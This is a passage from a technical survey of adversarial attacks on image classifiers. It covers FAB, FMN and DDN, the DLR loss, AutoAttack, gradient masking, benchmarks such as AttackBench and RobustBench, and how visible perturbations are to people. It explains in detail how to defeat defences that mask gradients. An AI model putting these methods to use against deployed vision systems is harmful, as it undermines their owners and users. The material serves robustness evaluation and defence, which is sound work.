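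| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 after 110 | 4.22 after 799 | 0.67 after 67 |
| DDN | 1.46 after 12 | 1.71 after 136 | 0.64 after 13 |
| FAB | 1.45 after 14 | 1.36 after 60 | 0.66 after 18 |
| FMN | 1.41 after 16 | 1.23 after 94 | 0.61 after 28 |

The newer attacks need about 60% to 90% fewer passes than Carlini–Wagner in these tests. The reduction is smaller than DDN's in the earlier table because all the attacks were limited to short runs here. The total computation was also greater than these counts suggest, because the researchers ran each attack at least ten times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result.

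On two of the three networks, the final perturbation sizes are nearly equal, so the attacks differ mainly in speed. On the third, an adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, when stopped early, gave a median perturbation more than three times the size of FMN's. Anyone relying on that result would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. FMN's clearest reductions in perturbation size were under L1. On some adversarially trained models it did no better than the other attacks, and Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images may be the reason.

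### Following the boundary

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, based their attack, FAB, on DeepFool instead of PGD. Like DeepFool, FAB approximates the curved boundary with a flat one at each step, but it modifies DeepFool's method in several ways to keep the result close to the original image.

First, FAB accounts for the valid pixel range when computing the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. In the example with a score of 0.6 and weights (3, −1, 0.5), suppose the first value can fall by only 0.05. DeepFool would compute (−0.176, 0.059, −0.029) and then clip the first entry to −0.05, which leaves a score of about 0.38, so the classification doesn't change. FAB finds the smallest change within the limit, (−0.05, 0.36, −0.18), which brings the score to exactly zero.

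FAB also pulls each step back towards the original image x. Let P denote the nearest valid point on the flat boundary. DeepFool would move from the current image $x_k$ to $P(x_k)$, whereas FAB takes a weighted average:

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_k) + \alpha\,P(x).$$

Both points lie on the flat boundary, so their weighted average does too. The weight α grows as the current image gets further from the boundary compared with the original, up to a cap of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As in DeepFool, a small overshoot helps the image cross the boundary.

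When the classifier's answer changes, FAB keeps 90% of the perturbation and continues from there, whereas DeepFool would have stopped. FAB repeatedly crosses the boundary and steps back, which moves it along the boundary towards the original image. A final search uses three forward passes to look for a closer crossing on the line between the best adversarial example and the original.

Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB. The attack has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. The standard version needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A version that needs less computation targets one likely wrong class at a time, though any misclassification counts as a success.

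With ten restarts, FAB took 1,209 seconds to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3,691 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five L2 budgets, FAB lowered average robust accuracy to 36.4%, compared with 45.1% for Carlini–Wagner and 56.1% for DeepFool. PGD with 100 restarts lowered it to 44.9%, though part of the gap between PGD and FAB comes from one MNIST model on which PGD does very badly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under both L2 and L∞.

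### What a list of distances adds

An attack with a fixed budget of 0.5 gives the same result for an image whose nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.01 as for one whose nearest is at 0.49. If the distance is known for each image, the analyst can count the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds any given ε and plot robust accuracy against ε.

Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on five images have sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and those for model B have sizes 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 1.5 and 2. At a budget of 0.5, A still classifies three images correctly and B two, so A looks better. At a budget of 1, A classifies none correctly and B still classifies two. Both results are correct, but accuracy at one budget doesn't show how the models compare at another.

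Such crossings occur among real models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, traced these curves for 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and ten for ImageNet. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞, every ImageNet model moved at least two places. But only one pair of L∞ curves crossed beyond the customary budget, so the usual L∞ rankings are more stable beyond that budget than the L2 ones.

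PGD can also produce a curve, but the attacker has to run it again for each budget. For five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein's PGD runs took 31,900 seconds, while a single FAB run with the same number of restarts took 12,093. The gap narrows if the analyst skips images that the attack has already broken at a smaller budget. Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to use FMN's rule, which shrinks the limit after a success and widens it after a failure. Their pool of attacks still includes FMN and DDN.

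The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that works, and a weak attack can badly overestimate that change. Rony and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against L∞ attacks. At an L2 budget of 1.5, DeepFool's distances gave a robust accuracy of 93.1%. The figure fell to 67.3% when the researchers used the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image. Analysts now commonly combine attacks this way, and independent rankings are based on how close each attack comes to the combined result.

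The distance also doesn't measure how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer. With κ = 0, the search ends where the top two logits are almost equal, so the classifier barely prefers the wrong class. A tiny further change, even rounding to whole brightness levels, can restore the right answer. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, and the classifier often misclassifies its images with high confidence. An attacker who needs the wrong answer to survive small changes to the image would accept a larger perturbation, either by raising κ or by using all of a fixed perturbation budget.

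## When gradients mislead, and how success is measured

An attack that finds no adversarial example within the budget may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this makes a defence easier to refute than to prove, since one working attack refutes it but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Attacks can miss for reasons that have nothing to do with how robust the model is. The simplest is a rounding error.

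### Confidence and the vanishing gradient

By the chain rule, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is nearly certain of the true class y, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. All the weights in the sum are then close to 0, so the gradient is too.

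For the cat picture with logits 5, 3 and 1, the weights are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. If we multiply all three logits by 10, the answer is still cat, but the weights on cat and dog shrink to about two billionths. If we multiply them by 100, the probability of dog falls to $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$.

An L∞ attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But most networks compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. When the gradient's entries are around $10^{-87}$, the computer rounds them all to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

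Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.031. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and the attack had almost no effect. They then divided the model's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions, and the same attack began to work.

Their other tests of this model show the size of the error. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered it to 41.16%. The model's designers had not been misled, since they had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, but anyone relying on the standard cross-entropy attack would have estimated nearly twice that.

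### A loss that ignores scale

The loss that worked is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_r$ is the highest wrong-class logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator is $z_r$ minus the true class's logit, as in Carlini and Wagner's loss. For the cat picture, the DLR is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. When a perturbation moves the cat and dog logits to 3.9 and 4.1, the DLR becomes 0.2/3.1, or about 0.06. It is positive only when the classifier is wrong, and it lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right.

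Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that constant, which cancels. Neither change therefore affects the loss at a given image or its gradient. Carlini and Wagner's loss is also unaffected by shifts, but its gradient scales with the logits, so extreme scaling could still mask the gradient.

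The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target t happened to have the third-largest logit, the numerator $z_t - z_y$ would be exactly the negative of the denominator for as long as the image stayed correctly classified. The loss would be stuck at −1 and have no gradient. Croce and Hein avoid this by averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

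The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare step rules, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by up to 5.5 points, while Auto-PGD's step rule had lowered it by less than one point compared with the best fixed setting. The last two averages are close, but on individual models Carlini and Wagner's loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

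### Gradient masking

Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients don't help an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and they developed an attack for each of three such designs.

One kind of defence passes the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as a denoising filter, before classifying it. The attacker runs this step normally on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats the step as if it had returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true, because a denoiser is meant to alter the image only slightly. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but on average they point in a useful direction. The forward pass has to use the real step. Against one defence, an attack that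 used the approximation on both passes failed completely.

Another design adds randomness, for example by randomly transforming each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

The remaining design feeds the output of a computation back into it many times, which creates a very deep network whose gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and can therefore skip the loop so that the gradient no longer has to pass through it.

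Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%, when tested without any adversarial training their designers had combined with them. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55% accuracy.

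Usable gradients make a test of robustness more trustworthy, but a model that has them can still fail the test. Of the two defences with usable gradients, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, while a variant that used weaker attacks during training kept only 15% at half that budget.

The same paper gives five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
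- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on size fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

### AutoAttack

No single attack is reliable against every kind of masking, so Croce and Hein combined four that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack consists of:

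1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, the boundary-following minimum-norm attack, aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way.
4. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and it gets 5,000 queries per image.

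The first three attacks run for 100 iterations per target. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The user has no settings to choose.

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that gave the same answer every time, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The gap was over 10 points for 13 models and over 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a test with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Eight of the CIFAR-10 models had been reported as more robust than Mądry's model but were less robust under AutoAttack.

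The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 defences, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Control of the network's level sets (the model with huge logits) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
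| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| A replacement for cross-entropy in training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained model in the first row, the white-box attacks give roughly the same robust accuracy. On the last model, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy from 89.48% to zero. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes. FAB didn't fool it on any image, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with twice the queries and ten restarts on 500 images, accuracy fell further, to 8.0%.

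The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all 49 models. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while FAB fell as much as 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and the cross-entropy attack 89.

The warning signs can also appear when a model's robustness is real. Square Attack matched or beat the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST models, including one with proven robustness. The proof guarantees that model a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Few models have a proven bound and an attack result this close together. In 2020, methods that prove robustness were not competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

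Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out the FAB attack because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change in the classifier makes the attack fail. All nine were less robust than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### Debugging a failed attack

Guidelines alone have not prevented bad tests of robustness. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) note that other researchers found inflated robustness claims for 13 defences published after Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice on evaluation. Pintor and colleagues propose monitoring the attack as one would debug a program, with a numerical check for each of six failures.

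| What goes wrong | Automatic check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero or computing it gives an error | Approximate that part on the backward pass |
| Gradients are random or noisy | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| The attack throws away a success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
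| The attack stops too soon | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Take more steps or change their size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model that the attacker used, but not the real one | Include the missing part in the attack |
| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with no limit on size | Change the loss |

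The third failure is a software bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the run even when the classifier labelled that image correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. An attack can also stop too soon. The designers of two earlier defences had tested them with only seven and ten steps of PGD.

The first four remedies are routine, but the last two require someone to understand the defence. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that passes all six checks may still miss adversarial examples. They compare this with software testing, which can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

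*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a framework that automatically runs similar checks before the main attacks. One compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, the k-winners-take-all network would fail when the white-box attack uses cross-entropy, where the gap is 19.6 points, but pass when it uses targeted DLR, where the gap is 11.9. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a model whose gradients are badly masked.

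### A classifier trained by reward

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) is a good test of these ideas because it reports a large gain in robustness and the results of enough other attacks to check it. Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each training image, the network picks a class, half the time completely at random and otherwise according to its own probabilities. A correct pick earns a reward of 1, and training makes rewarded picks more likely.

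This method amounts to ordinary training with updates skipped at random, most often on the hardest images. A correct pick leads to the usual cross-entropy update, while a wrong pick earns no reward and leaves the network unchanged. With ten classes, a network that is confident in the right answer is updated about 55% of the time, and one that is badly wrong is updated about 5% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower. The gap under PGD was smaller on CIFAR-100 (13.06% against 2.53%) and on a 100-class version of ImageNet (18.04% against 5.72%).

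The PGD attack had an L2 limit of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 and enough to change every pixel value by about 32 brightness levels. Rony and colleagues had found adversarial examples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.15. If 250 steps of PGD can't fool the classifier on half the images with more than 40 times that distance available, a flawed attack is a more likely explanation than a robust classifier.

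The paper's other tests support this. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the table, "adversarial training" refers to a mild form based on FGSM with a budget of 3/255.

| Training | PGD | Images computed on the ordinary network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, after Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00% | 5.81% | 15.42% | 11.6% |
| Reward | 55.77% | 8.29% | 16.71% | 11.96% |
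| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 4.96% | 9.53% | 24.87% | 19.55% |
| Reward, with adversarial training | 48.63% | 30.88% | 36.27% | 32.41% |

Perturbations computed on the ordinary network lowered the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy when attacked directly. A black-box attack therefore beat a white-box one, which shows that PGD had missed some adversarial examples when it used the network's own gradients. Under AutoAttack, the advantage of reward training shrank to about one point or less. The AutoAttack runs presumably had a smaller budget, since the ordinary network was more accurate under them than under PGD. If so, the reward-trained network was less accurate under the smaller budget than under the larger one, which should not happen if both attacks work properly.

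To find out why PGD had failed, Zou and colleagues compared the directions of its successive gradients. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the reward-trained one, where each step therefore tended to undo part of the one before. PGD couldn't adapt because its step size is fixed. Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, succeeded with the same loss function.

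The researchers say that reward training on its own leaves the adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find, but they present it as a useful addition to adversarial training. The last row of the table gives this some support. The combination also did better against attacks that don't use its gradients, which masking alone would not explain. However, it was trained for 20 times as many passes through the data and compared with a weak baseline, and nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for it. PGD results also put the two reward-trained networks in the wrong order. Plain reward training appears more robust under PGD, but the combination is two to four times as accurate under every other attack in the table.

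### Ranking the attacks

Attacks also need fair tests, because new ones are usually published with comparisons that favour them, often because the rival attacks had fewer gradient computations or poor settings. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented in its final form in 2025, gives every attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The software counts the passes from outside the attack and stops it at the limit. It also records the best adversarial example found, so an attack isn't penalised for a bug that makes it return its last image instead of its best.

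The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The researchers tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some of which were defended. To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, they ran the fixed-budget attacks at different budgets to find the smallest that worked on each image.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved. For each image, the researchers take the smallest perturbation that any implementation found. These distances give a reference curve of robust accuracy against budget, which reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_0$. If A is the area under an attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, $A^*$ is the area under the reference curve and ρ is the clean accuracy, then

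$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack found have sizes 0.2 and 0.6. An attack that finds 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.45, against 0.4 for the reference. Its optimality is (0.6 − 0.45)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 75%. An attack that always matches the reference scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores zero. The reference is only the best that these implementations found, so the score would not account for a closer adversarial example that they all missed.

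The table gives the leading attacks, with scores averaged over the models for each dataset.

| | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% |
| ImageNet | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1%, basic iterative method 97.3% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

Under L2, DDN led on ImageNet and tied with Auto-PGD for first on CIFAR-10, where it ran in well under half the time. Targeted Auto-PGD led under L∞ on both datasets. The leads were small, and on ImageNet the older basic iterative method came within two points of first place under both norms.

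FGSM scored 62.9% and the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5%, both near the bottom for L∞ on CIFAR-10. The limit on passes especially hurt the Carlini–Wagner attack because it runs a long search over c. DeepFool fooled the models on 98.6% of images but scored 40.6% under L2 because its adversarial examples were rarely close to the original images.

Scores often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 26% in the ART library, which by default used five random starts instead of one and so ran out of passes. That setting might do no harm if more passes were allowed. On ImageNet under L2, the inventors' code, which used cross-entropy loss by default, scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used DLR loss, scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming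 errors, including some that made three of the attacks crash in certain conditions.

### Success rates in 2026

An attack's success rate depends on the budget ε, so Cinà and colleagues define it as a function of ε. For example, in their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 92.82% clean accuracy at two L∞ budgets. Its accuracy fell to 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255, which means the attack overturned 54% of the model's correct answers at the smaller budget and 93% at the larger. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the attack and the model.

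The choice of model matters just as much. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under attack, whether the budget is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. Undefended ImageNet networks do no better. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack fooled Inception v3 on every photograph.

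Defended models have improved steadily. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mądry's 2018 model kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues trained on additional unlabelled images and raised the record from 52.58% to 56.30% under the strongest attack they knew. The leading model in late 2020 had 65.87%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models that the leaderboard listed in July 2026. The table's last column shows the share of the top model's correct answers that the attack made wrong.

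| Dataset and budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Top model, clean | Top model, robust | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

Against the best-defended models at the usual L∞ budgets, the attack succeeds about one time in five on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half as large, so the similar rates don't mean that the two problems are equally hard. The rate for the top CIFAR-10 model rises from 20% to 25% if images it misclassified before the attack count as successes.

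The figures are upper limits on robustness, and those for the four leaders call for particular caution because all four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in an already trained network's internal features. This can also flatten gradients, so attacks designed for MeanSparse would be a more convincing test than a standard set. *RobustBench* invites such attacks from outside researchers, partly to stop new defences from adapting to AutoAttack. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so stronger defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

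Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The top robust model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points below on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Measured against the best ordinary models, the average gap was 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 17.9 on ImageNet. It fell to 7.6 and 8.5 points when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

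The leaderboard gives little information about large pretrained vision encoders, which are general-purpose networks trained on huge image collections and then adapted to many tasks. Of its 30 ImageNet models, 29 used no extra training data. A robust accuracy of 62% for a specialised, adversarially trained classifier does not predict how such an encoder would perform under the same attack.

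## How visible the changes are, and whether they survive rounding, compression and printing

Researchers often call dense perturbations imperceptible, but most infer this from a small norm and don't test it on people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human vision, and half used them because other papers did.

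### A little everywhere or a lot in a few places

On an Inception v3 input, changing every value by about one brightness level has the same L2 length as moving four values from one end of the range to the other. But the eye responds mainly to contrast between neighbouring points, so a pixel that has gone from black to white usually stands out. A one-level change across the image is harder to see because it is less than half a percent of the range, and because neighbouring values often move in opposite directions, so the noise partly averages out when the eye blurs them together.

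Sen and colleagues measured how much a photograph must change before people notice. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant started with an unaltered photograph and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. On a photograph of a panda, the median participant noticed an FGSM perturbation when it had changed the pixel values by about 4 levels on average. When the change affected only 96 scattered pixels, the median was 31 levels. At these thresholds, the FGSM perturbation contained about 120 times as much total change as the 96-pixel one.

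Dense perturbations are therefore hard to see relative to their total size, but they can still be visible. A change of four levels is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and equal to the usual ImageNet budget. On a photograph of a macaw, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels.

The test made detection easy, since participants knew to expect a change and could flip back to the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out that visibility depends on how long people look and whether they are searching for differences. Someone who sees only the altered photograph may take the perturbation for camera noise. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio judged that changes of up to 16 levels look like slight noise,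 if people notice them at all, but they did not test this on viewers.

How visible a change is depends on its pattern as well as its size. When Sen and colleagues moved every value in the panda photograph towards mid-grey, which only lowers the contrast, the median participant noticed the change once it reached 9.5 levels, more than twice the figure for FGSM. The same change confined to a central square was visible at 6 levels, probably because the square had an edge. On a photograph of a cat, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 62 levels, but noticed them at 37 levels when the values were around the eyes. Many participants never noticed a single red value changed by 128 levels.

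Noise shows most where the picture has little detail, such as clear sky or evenly lit skin. Fur, grass and gravel hide it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) add that small changes can look larger in dark regions. An L∞ budget allows the same change in sky as in fur. Changes made with a large budget are visible almost anywhere. Kurakin and colleagues found that with FGSM at 128 levels, even people could no longer recognise the picture.

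### What the norms miss

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) objects that Lp norms weigh all pixels equally, although people pay more attention to edges and salient parts of an image. Small shifts also produce disproportionately large norms. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two CIFAR-10 images, one of a dog and one of a horse, that fool a network after a slight shift and rotation. Each change has an L2 norm of at least 15.8, over 30 times the customary limit of 0.5, yet both animals still look the same.

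Sharif and colleagues then tested the opposite error, in which the norm is small but the picture looks different. They asked 399 people to label 25 small images each. One group saw originals, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people too. The perturbations were about the same size in the last two groups. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

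| Dataset and perturbation size | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ size of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the MNIST images in the last column, a member of the team redrew digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, so a small L0 size (the number of pixels changed) evidently doesn't guarantee that people will still see the original digit.

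The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against the usual budgets. An L2 length of 6 is 12 times the customary limit, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that misleading people may be impossible with smaller changes. The study also measured whether people still recognised the object, which they can do even when the picture is obviously noisy.

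### Limiting a perceptual distance instead

An attacker can replace the norm with a measure meant to follow human vision. The oldest in common use is structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares small patches of two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_0\mu + C_1}{\mu_0^2+\mu^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_0\sigma + C_2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{0x} + C_3}{\sigma_0\sigma+C_3}.$$

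Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the average brightnesses of the original and altered patches, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{0x}$ is their covariance. The small constants prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

This measure does capture the difference between sky and fur. Suppose an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness levels, to a perfectly flat patch and to a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both changes have the same L2 length, but with the usual constants the flat patch scores about 0.69 and the textured patch about 0.995.

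Sharif and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ attack that raised SSIM after each step for one group and lowered it for the other. People's accuracy was 79% on the first group and 36% on the second. SSIM therefore carries information that the L∞ norm lacks, but its scores can also be misleading. The slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36 against its original. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with added noise.

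A newer measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs both images through a trained network, scales the activations at each position to unit length, and computes the distance between the two sets. Its designers also fitted weights to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines an adversarial example as any misclassified image within a set LPIPS distance of the original, with no limit on the pixel norm. Bringing an image back within that distance is harder than clipping pixel values, because the distance depends on a network.

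That dependence also makes LPIPS vulnerable to attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports ImageNet perturbations of at most 0.05, about 13 levels, that produce a large LPIPS distance, and proposes a more robust version. Sen and colleagues found a similar problem with a simpler distance based on Inception's last hidden layer. On the macaw photograph, a just-noticeable scatter of red dots moved the network's features by 1.8, while a just-noticeable PGD perturbation moved them by 13.6, as expected of an attack designed to disturb that network.

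Attackers can also limit the change in colour. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents an attack that can minimise the CIEDE2000 colour difference, which manufacturers use to check the colours of displays and printed materials. A difference below 1 is generally invisible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Raising a mid-grey by two brightness levels gives a difference of about 0.75, and by eight levels about 3. FGSM often moves a pixel's red, green and blue values in different directions, which changes the hue and gives larger differences. However, the formula compares single colours and the attack adds up the results over all pixels, so neither accounts for whether the area around a pixel is smooth or textured.

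None of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested fitted their participants' responses. If a measure matched human vision, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size under that measure. All the pixel norms failed this test, as did SSIM, the network features and a distance between brightness distributions. The L3 norm, which attacks seldom use, came closest. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS or CIEDE2000.

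### Whether the perturbations influence people

A perturbation could affect people's answers even if they dismiss it as noise. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people, using attacks on an ensemble of ten networks. They put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

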